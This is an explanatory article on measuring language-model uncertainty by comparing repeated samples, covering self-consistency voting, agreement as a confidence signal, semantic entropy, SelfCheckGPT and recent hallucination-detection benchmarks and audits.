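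*Beam search* produces a list of different answers and the probability of each. At each step it extends its partial answers by one token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each answer by its share of the list's total probability, then add up the weights of the answers that differ in meaning from the one under test. Without the weights, ten different answers would look like complete disagreement even if one of them had 95 percent of the probability.

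In an example question about who sang "Thriller", two of five random draws gave "Michael Jackson", for a confidence of 0.4. Beam search listed "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" separately, with a combined weight of 0.58.

Unlike random sampling, beam search has no sampling noise, but it leaves out every answer that isn't on its list, so its estimate can be off by at most the total probability of those answers. The standard error from M random draws is at most 1/(2√M), or 0.158 for ten draws. Beam search with ten answers must therefore be more accurate, on average, whenever its list covers more than 84.2 percent of the probability. Only 22.7 percent of the trivia questions met this condition, but it assumes the worst case, and beam search is often more accurate without meeting it.

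Fadeeva and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of questions, using a score that is 0 if a detector does no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if it discards the worst answers first. For their simplest measure of disagreement, beam search raised the score from 0.505 to 0.543 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.477 to 0.478 with the base version of Qwen 3 8B. The advantage was clearest for short answers and disappeared when answers reached about seven tokens. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, beam search raised the score from 0.206 to 0.252, but the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored higher, at 0.292, without any comparison of answers.

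Longer answers need a different approach, since they rarely repeat word for word but often repeat in meaning. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, push each new draw away from meanings that have already come up. As the model writes, a second model estimates how similar the unfinished answer is to each earlier one. The sampler then adjusts the probability of each candidate token:

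log q = log p − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

Here p is the model's own probability, q is the adjusted probability before rescaling, and λ sets how strongly similarity lowers it. When λ is 2, a token that brings the similarity to 0.9 keeps about a sixth of its original probability.

The resulting draws are deliberately unrepresentative, so simply counting them would exaggerate the model's uncertainty. Park and Cho correct for this by weighting each finished answer by the ratio of its original probability to its adjusted one. An answer that the steered sampler produces five times as often as the original model would gets a weight of one fifth. On four sets of questions, their method matched or beat the alternatives and found more distinct meanings with the same number of draws. Strong steering makes the weights erratic, so Park and Cho add a statistical correction to stabilize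 them. Like beam search, their method needs token probabilities.

### Temperature zero and cached answers

Outputs can differ even at temperature zero, because rounding depends on the order in which a server does its arithmetic. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that providers change hardware and software, and may replace a model without changing its name. It cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

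Engineers disagree about whether to eliminate this variation. Thinking Machines Lab regards it as a bug and has shown that software can keep the arithmetic in the same order, so that a prompt gives identical output however busy the server is, though this slows the system down. Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default. They say that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that a single fixed output per prompt hides rare failures, including unsafe ones, that appear only over many draws. They accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

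Their argument counts against testing a model on one answer per prompt, but not against reproducible arithmetic. With deterministic software, a tester can run a prompt at temperature 1 with fifty different random seeds and get fifty independent draws that anyone else can regenerate.

Response caching can make a model look more stable than it is. Some applications store the response to each prompt and return the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again. Ten calls with the same prompt then return ten identical answers, but the model has produced only one draw. Reusing one random seed for every call can have the same effect. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem because it stores only the model's processing of the prompt, and the model still generates a new answer each time.

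Stored copies are easy to spot when answers are long. For a 200-token answer in which the most likely token has a 99 percent chance at each step, the probability that ten independent draws match word for word is less than one in 70 million. One-word answers can easily match without caching, so the tester has to turn the cache off or check that each call generated new tokens.

### Changing the day

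Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in 2026. Staff hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and when a user asks in different ways.

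Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. In a few cases the models were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Other faults wouldn't necessarily show up as disagreement, because a chatbot could repeat the same mistake every day for ten weeks. For example, some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

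A different answer on a different day doesn't show that the model has changed. If a chatbot has a constant 80 percent chance of answering correctly and a tester asks once a day, it will be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday 16 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8). To distinguish an effect of the day from ordinary randomness, the tester needs several draws on each day, and the answers have to differ more between days than within a day. Even then, the facts may have changed, in which case a model that kept giving the same answer would be wrong.

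### Changing the form of the question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated draws with small changes to the question. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

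Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family of prompt variations. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names the top three as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (92.4 percent) and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

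Much of the drop among the best models could come from small failure rates compounding over repeated tries. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The drop still matters, because a business that automates a task needs every run to succeed.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random selection of easy questions would probably produce smaller gaps. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text.

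## Using agreement on short answers as confidence

Agreement is easiest to measure on short answers, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, because a program can compare them exactly. Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times with its randomness on, asking it to reason before it answers.
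2. Extract the final answer from each draw and ignore the reasoning.
3. Count how many draws give each answer.
4. Return the most common answer.

One of their examples is a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. When PaLM-540B always took the most likely token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two random draws reached the right answer, 25, by different calculations.

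If the program that extracts answers treats 26 and 26.00 as different, it will report disagreement where there is none. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to break ties and what to do with draws that contain no readable answer.

People count matching answers both to choose a better answer and to estimate whether that answer is right. Voting improves accuracy if the most common answer is right more often than a single draw. Agreement works as a confidence score if it is higher when the vote is right than when it is wrong. Either can succeed without the other. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and each draw has a 60 percent chance of being right on 90 of them and a 40 percent chance on the other 10. With a few hundred draws per question, voting will raise accuracy from 58 to about 90 percent, but agreement will be about 0.6 on all 100 questions, so it won't distinguish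 the 10 that the vote gets wrong. Suppose instead that a model is unanimous on the questions it knows and favors the wrong answer by 60 to 40 on the others. Agreement then identifies every error, but voting lowers accuracy, because a single draw would be right on 40 percent of the questions the model doesn't know.

Wang and colleagues proposed using agreement both to improve answers and to estimate confidence, though most of their experiments concern the first use. Hoshino et al. (2026) also found that self-consistency improved results on both the reasoning and the factual-recall questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It reached 89 percent accuracy with GPT-4o.

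### What voting does to the odds

Take a question with two possible answers and 11 independent draws, each with probability p of being right. The vote is right if at least six draws are:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 draws are right. The vote is right 75 percent of the time if p is 0.6 and 25 percent of the time if p is 0.4.

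| Chance that one draw is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Extra draws make the model's most common answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it is right. If a model were right 60 percent of the time on half of a test's two-choice questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half, voting would raise its accuracy on the first half and lower it on the second, leaving the average at 50 percent.

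The level of agreement on a two-answer question doesn't indicate whether the model usually gives the right answer or the wrong one. Any given split, such as 8 to 3, is equally likely whether the model is right 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. If 8 of 11 draws agree, the majority answer has an 88 percent chance of being right in the first case and a 12 percent chance in the second. Across an equal mix of such questions, it is right half the time. High agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right only if the model favors the right answer on most questions of that type, which can't be determined from the draws alone.

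With more than two possible answers, the accuracy of the vote also depends on whether the wrong draws match each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of a tester who takes nine draws from a stored pool containing 12 wrong responses. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the wrong responses are all the same, and 97.8 percent if they are all different. These figures correspond to a pool of 20, so a single draw would be right 40 percent of the time in both cases. Wrong answers often match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that they matched more often when a model's reasoning mode was on, and that weighting the votes by confidence never beat a plain majority.

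### An audit of 265,000 draws

The largest test of agreement as a confidence score on short answers is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which uses data from the coursework of 53 graduate students in computer science. Each student put assigned questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models from 2025 and sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The others came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students' assignments overlapped, so the data contain 5,300 sets of 50 responses on 394 questions.

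Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. The correlation is 0 if agreement tends to be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it rises toward 1 as agreement separates them better. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. All twelve values stayed positive when Ding allowed for students sharing the same questions.

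The correlations were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as expected from the voting arithmetic. A model rarely repeats an answer when guessing among a thousand numbers, but it has to when guessing among four letters. The table gives the GPQA results, which used the students' direct prompts except where step-by-step reasoning is noted.

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Rank correlation | Sets with agreement of at least 0.8 | Error rate in those sets |
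|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, was the most consistent but no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. When at least 80 percent of gpt-4.1's draws agreed, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent over all sets. Filtering by agreement therefore lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points.

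Requiring unanimous agreement doesn't help much. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that gpt-4.1 was right on only 59 percent of the GPQA sets in which all 50 draws agreed. For gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 83 percent. Their AUROCs for agreement ranged from 0.61 for gpt-4.1 on GPQA to 0.85 for gpt-4.1-mini on AIME.

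Because the students wrote their own prompts, Zhang and colleagues could test whether agreement within one prompt held across prompts. They paired sets of 50 responses that different students had sampled from gpt-4.1-mini on the same question. The most common answer differed in 40 percent of the GPQA pairs and 82 percent of the AIME pairs. Even when at least 98 percent of the responses in one GPQA set gave the same answer, the most common answer in the other student's set was different 17 percent of the time. Prompt wording is probably not the only cause of these differences, because the students may also have reached different versions of the model.

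### Position, stated confidence and other models

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected an option's position rather than its content. For 48 of the questions, Ding drew 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders. A model that picks an answer for its content should pick the same content when its letter changes. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35 percent of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56 percent for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whatever option was there, although D was right on a quarter of the questions. The accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer fell from 50 to 29 percent after shuffling, but with 48 questions the uncertainty ranges overlap.

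An alternative to measuring agreement is to ask the model how confident it is. Ding compared the two on 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31. The correlation was 0.21 for the model's own rating from 0 to 100, averaged over ten requests, and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The model also gave a usable rating on only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of 50 AIME questions.

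To see whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI's models, Ding asked three Anthropic models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 0.94, but its most common answer was right on 58 percent of questions, compared with 63 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, Opus was wrong 36 percent of the time and Sonnet 20 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, was wrong 43 percent of the time. On the 14 questions that both Sonnet and OpenAI's gpt-4.1 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance given the letters each tends to choose. Ding couldn't control the temperature or turn off the Claude models' internal reasoning, and so calls this check exploratory.

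The main audit used classroom data. Students may have shared code or ideas, so their results may not be fully independent, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. A few GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which makes some right answers look like confident errors. Ding repeated part of the work on 48 questions with fixed model versions and 20 draws each. In this rerun, gpt-4.1 again had higher agreement than gpt-4.1-mini (0.89 against 0.82) with the same accuracy (48 percent). The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for gpt-4.1. The audit's main results also come from models without built-in reasoning, so the exact error rates don't carry over to current frontier reasoning models.

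### When voting makes an answer worse

If a model favors a wrong answer, voting turns a likely error into a nearly certain one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna took 64 draws per question at temperature 0.7 and compared the chance that a single draw is right with the chance that the vote is right. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. It still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

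Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average because the gains are larger than the losses. If the right option appears in 20 percent of draws and one wrong option in 60 percent, voting lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If the right option appears in 40 percent of draws and three wrong options in 20 percent each, voting raises accuracy by nearly 60 points. In the actual data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

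Bahuguna found the pattern on 47 questions and, before testing the other 151, publicly recorded a prediction that voting would hurt on at least a third of them. Voting hurt on 60.3 percent of the 151 for Qwen and 65.6 percent for Llama. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama was barely more accurate than random guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the classroom data. On GPQA questions that gpt-4.1-nano answered correctly about 13 percent of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points, but it helped on easy questions.

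Agreement didn't show where voting would help. Qwen's most common answer was right on 34 percent of questions when agreement was below 0.5, 28 percent when it was between 0.5 and 0.75, and 53 percent when it was above 0.75. For Llama, the figures were 30, 33 and 29 percent. Bahuguna also tried a rule that took eight draws, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always taking 64 draws, but it used an average of 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, so it saved computing time without improving the answers.

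Bahuguna treats this rule's failure as unexplained. The rule may have failed partly because eight draws and 64 draws usually have the same winner. If the model gives a wrong answer most often, choosing between the two votes can't correct it. That wouldn't explain why Llama's most consistent answers were no better than its others, but only 35 answers were in the most consistent group, so that result could be due to chance.

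The model's token probabilities didn't help either. When one of Qwen's draws ended in a different letter from the most common one, the model typically still gave that letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best option. The reasoning had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote it, so the uncertainty showed only with resampling, when separate draws reasoned differently.

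### A favorable case

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report much better results on easier material. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five responses to each at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions requiring a strict output format, such as listing three colors as a JSON array (a standard data format).

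| Five draws | Prompt-and-model pairs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagree | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

With five draws and no special software, a user could have found 61 of the 101 errors by checking 99 answers. For the other 40, the model gave the same wrong answer in all five draws, so no threshold on agreement would have caught them. The AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, so its AUROC is uncertain, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77.

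The AUROC varied widely by type of task, from 0.963 for the formatting instructions to 0.680 for the mathematics problems and 0.656 for MMLU. For the formatting tasks, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each output followed the instruction, then measured agreement among the passes and fails rather than among the outputs themselves. Anyone who has such a program can run it on a single output to learn whether that output is right, so the 0.963 is weak evidence that agreement can substitute for checking.

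*Proxy Confidence* (2026) found the same kind of inflation in programming tasks. Agreement among programs had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 when measured by their results on public tests, which also reveal whether the code works. The AUROC was 0.52 to 0.64 when agreement was measured from the code's text alone.

The error rate among unanimous answers in the study by Arana and colleagues was low partly because the questions were easy. The models answered about 81 percent of all prompts correctly, and selecting unanimous answers cut the error rate from 19 to 9.5 percent. For gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning on GPQA, selecting unanimous answers cut the error rate proportionally more, from 42 to 17 percent. The remaining error rate was still nearly twice as high as in the study by Arana and colleagues because the questions were harder.

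### Where agreement is worth using

Agreement works best as a measure of confidence when answers are short, can be wrong in many ways, and come from a model that usually gets such questions right. In those conditions, disagreement is a good reason to check an answer. A system can also use agreement to decide when to stop drawing answers. In a simulation on the classroom data, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, which reduced the average number of draws from 50 to about 20 with no increase in errors. Sending the low-agreement questions to gpt-4.1 was less successful. Using gpt-4.1-mini for every question gave more right answers, because the larger model was no more accurate.

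Agreement is a poor reason to accept an answer to a hard multiple-choice question, because the model may favor a wrong option and has few others to choose from. It also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. *Proxy Confidence* tested five models on tasks that require issuing commands to other software, with five draws per task. The more often a model's draws were unanimous, the closer agreement's AUROC was to 0.5, with a correlation of −0.96 across the five models. In one dataset, all five draws agreed on about 95 percent of problems, so agreement can't rank those problems against each other, even if many of the answers are wrong.

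A user can check which situation applies by comparing a sample of unanimous answers with a trusted source. Fifty answers are enough to tell a low error rate from a high one. If 5 of the 50 are wrong, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from 4 to 21 percent, and if 20 are wrong, it runs from 28 to 54 percent. The sample has to use the same kind of question, model and prompt that the user will rely on, since changing any of these changed the error rate in the studies above.

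## Measuring disagreement in meaning

Ten free-text answers, unlike numbers or option letters, will often be ten different strings, so agreement is 0.1 whether the model knows the answer or is guessing. Counting shared words doesn't solve the problem. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" differ by one letter but name different targets. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share only one word but give the same answer.

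The same problem affects entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible answers. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent of the time and "London" 10 percent of the time. If we treat these as three answers, the entropy is 0.94, the same as for a model that answers Paris, Rome and London with those probabilities. Merging the two versions of "Paris" lowers the entropy to 0.33.

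### Semantic entropy step by step

To compute semantic entropy, a program first groups the sampled answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each *entails* the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing one direction isn't enough, because "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the second doesn't entail the first. The program also has to include the question with each answer, since an answer like "Paris" isn't a statement on its own.

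The method has four steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues took ten at temperature 1, plus a separate answer at temperature 0.1, which was the one they graded as right or wrong.
2. Take the draws one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. An entailment model, which can be a small classifier or a general language model, tests the pair in both directions.
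3. Add the draw to a group if both tests succeed, or start a new group if it matches none.
4. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c and compute the entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Ten draws with the same meaning require 9 comparisons, and ten with different meanings require 45.

The simpler way to estimate p(c) is to count the draws in each group. If ten draws fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is 0.

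| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Agreement depends only on the largest group, while entropy also reflects how the remaining draws are scattered.

The other version uses the model's token probabilities. The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each draw to get the probability of that exact wording. It adds these up within each group, then divides by the total so that the groups sum to 1. Suppose three draws are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The group totals are 0.70 and 0.05, which become 0.93 and 0.07 after the division, and the entropy is 0.24. Counting the draws instead would give two thirds and one third, for an entropy of 0.64. The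 probabilities show that "Lyon" was an unlikely draw, which can't be seen from the counts with so few draws.

The version that uses token probabilities tends to give long answers lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them up, which gives both answers 0.9. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the counting version did about as well, and it works with any model that returns text.

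### The Nature study

The main evidence for semantic entropy comes from a paper Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2024. They used 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models answered in full sentences. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the researchers checked its grading against human judgments.

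Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, which ignores meaning. P(True), which had 0.698, gives the model up to 20 solved examples, then shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether a particular one is true. A classifier trained on the model's internal states had 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

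These figures count every wrong answer, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, not learned misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning or lying. They therefore call their results a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. However, the test conditions probably helped the method. Some of the question sets come with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers withheld it because the models otherwise made too few errors to study. As a result, arbitrary guesses probably made up a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary use.

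### Checking single claims in long text

One entropy score for a whole paragraph isn't much use if, for example, two of its ten claims are wrong. Regenerating each sentence doesn't work either, because a biography may mention the subject's family in one sample and their profession in the next. That difference shows only that the model could have put the facts in a different order.

Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to longer text by turning each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and used a language model to split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. If more than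 half the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they gave that question the maximum entropy. They then averaged the entropy over the six questions to score the claim.

The scores separated true from false claims better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The procedure takes a lot of compute, since 150 claims with six questions each and three answers per question require 2,700 extra answers. Poorly targeted questions were its main source of error.

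SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the questions. It takes a main answer, draws several more answers to the same prompt, and checks each sentence of the main answer against them. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each extra draw contradicts the sentence, and the average is the sentence's score:

score = (1/K) × Σ P(draw k contradicts the sentence)

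If the probabilities that five draws contradict a sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the sentence's score is their average, 0.70. Another version compares the sentence with the most similar sentence in each draw and gives a high score when none is close.

Unlike semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. When ten draws fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees. The contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT would give a score of about 0.4 to an answer with the most common meaning and 0.9 to one with the rarest, assuming that the groups contradict each other. This version can miss invented details. If a biography mentions a prize that the other draws leave out, nothing contradicts the claim, so it can get a low score.

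In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) extended the approach with three detectors. One compares word frequencies and similarity, another uses entailment models, and the third asks a language model whether an answer fits with the other sampled answers. They tested the detectors on 1,908 sentences from biographies by GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The detectors worked well on the biographies. In mathematics they flagged wrong solutions but had trouble recognizing right ones, and training detectors specifically on mathematics didn't solve the problem.

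Because 86 percent of GPT-4o's solutions contained an error, a detector that flagged almost every solution would have caught nearly all the flawed ones. Muhammed and colleagues point out that two solutions can share most of their steps and end with different answers, or reach the same answer by different routes. When a problem has a short final answer, comparing only the final answers avoids both difficulties.

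### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy classes each pair of draws as either the same or different in meaning, so a small difference can have a large effect. Graded measures give each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. The simplest one subtracts the average similarity from 1. Suppose two draws say "1 October 1998" and one says "1998", and a program rates the year and the full date as 0.8 similar. The three pairs average 0.87, so the uncertainty is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy would put the year in its own group, giving 0.64 nats, more than half the maximum of 1.10 for three draws.

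More elaborate versions combine similarity with information from inside the model. SAR starts with how improbable each draw's wording is and reduces a draw's contribution when more probable draws resemble it. EigenScore represents each draw as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state and measures how widely these lists are spread. Graded measures can make the opposite mistake from strict grouping and rate "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as almost identical, even when the answer depends on the one letter that differs.

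### What newer benchmarks find

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*, with tasks including multiple-choice questions, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. They ran every dataset on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, all small open-weight models well behind the frontier. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as right or wrong. The methods that compare draws all used the same five draws per question. The AUROCs below are averages over the four models, calculated from the benchmark's results. The times are for Llama 3.2 3B and include generating the extra draws.

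| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Internal states, with training on labeled answers | 0.755 | 4.6 |
| MIND | Internal states, with training on labeled answers | 0.753 | 84.3 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's judgment of its own answer | 0.698 | 173.9 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.682 | 4.5 |
| Plain entropy | Five draws and their token probabilities | 0.665 | 435.3 |
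| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Text of five draws | 0.655 | 441.1 |
| Lexical similarity | Words shared by five draws | 0.645 | 435.3 |
| EigenScore | Internal states from five draws | 0.624 | 433.7 |
| Stated confidence | A number the model gives when asked | 0.608 | 10.9 |
| Semantic entropy | Five draws, their token probabilities and an entailment model | 0.599 | 443.8 |

Semantic entropy did worse than plain entropy, the opposite of the *Nature* result. It also did worse than perplexity, which measures how improbable an output's wording is under the model and needs no extra samples. Semantic entropy averaged 0.62 and perplexity 0.72 across seven datasets with the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

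Despite the drop from 0.790, semantic entropy still worked on TriviaQA, the trivia set that both studies used, where it scored between 0.71 and 0.79. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, it scored between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Two solutions with different working rarely entail each other, even when they reach the same answer. The weighting may also have lowered the scores, because Li and colleagues used the log-probability of each whole sequence and describe no adjustment for length. These log-probabilities can differ by 10 between two long solutions, which would give one draw about 22,000 times the weight of the other and an entropy near zero even if the answers disagreed. But plain entropy also beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA with all four models, so long answers can't be the whole explanation.

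The top scores in the table also need caution, because SAPLMA and MIND learned from labeled answers to the same datasets used to test them, while semantic entropy and perplexity used no labels. Detectors trained on labels can fail on unfamiliar material. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained one on the internal states of four Mistral and Llama models as they answered questions about capitals. Its AUROC in Urdu averaged 0.70 when it was trained on Urdu answers, but 0.52 when it was trained on English ones.

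The benchmark may also overstate how well its weakest detectors perform. Li and colleagues used the test data to choose the direction of each score, so if a detector's scores ran backwards on a dataset, they were reversed. No detector can then fall below 0.5, and chance pushes a useless one above it, especially on small datasets such as HumanEval, which had 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by a measure of consistency between five draws, at 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so anyone adopting it for a new model should check on some questions with known answers that high scores go with errors.

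Users who can see only text have fewer methods to choose from. In the OpenHalDet tests, SelfCheckGPT did better on average than stated confidence but took about forty times as long. Users who can see token probabilities should try perplexity before generating more samples.

### False alarms

Semantic entropy can be high even when the model's answers are correct, because the program has split one answer into several. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and correct.

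A looser rule avoids this. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But this rule can hide real disagreement, because "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" is the first member of a group, the program compares the other two only with it and puts all three together, for an entropy of 0. If one of the full dates comes first, the other full date starts a new group. The result depends on the order of the draws, so a tester who uses this rule should compare each draw with every member of a group.

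How finely to group answers depends on the question. If it asks for the decade of an event, "1998" and "1994" can be grouped together, but if it asks for a legal deadline, even two days in the same week must be kept apart. The tester can account for this by stating the required precision in the instructions to the entailment model.

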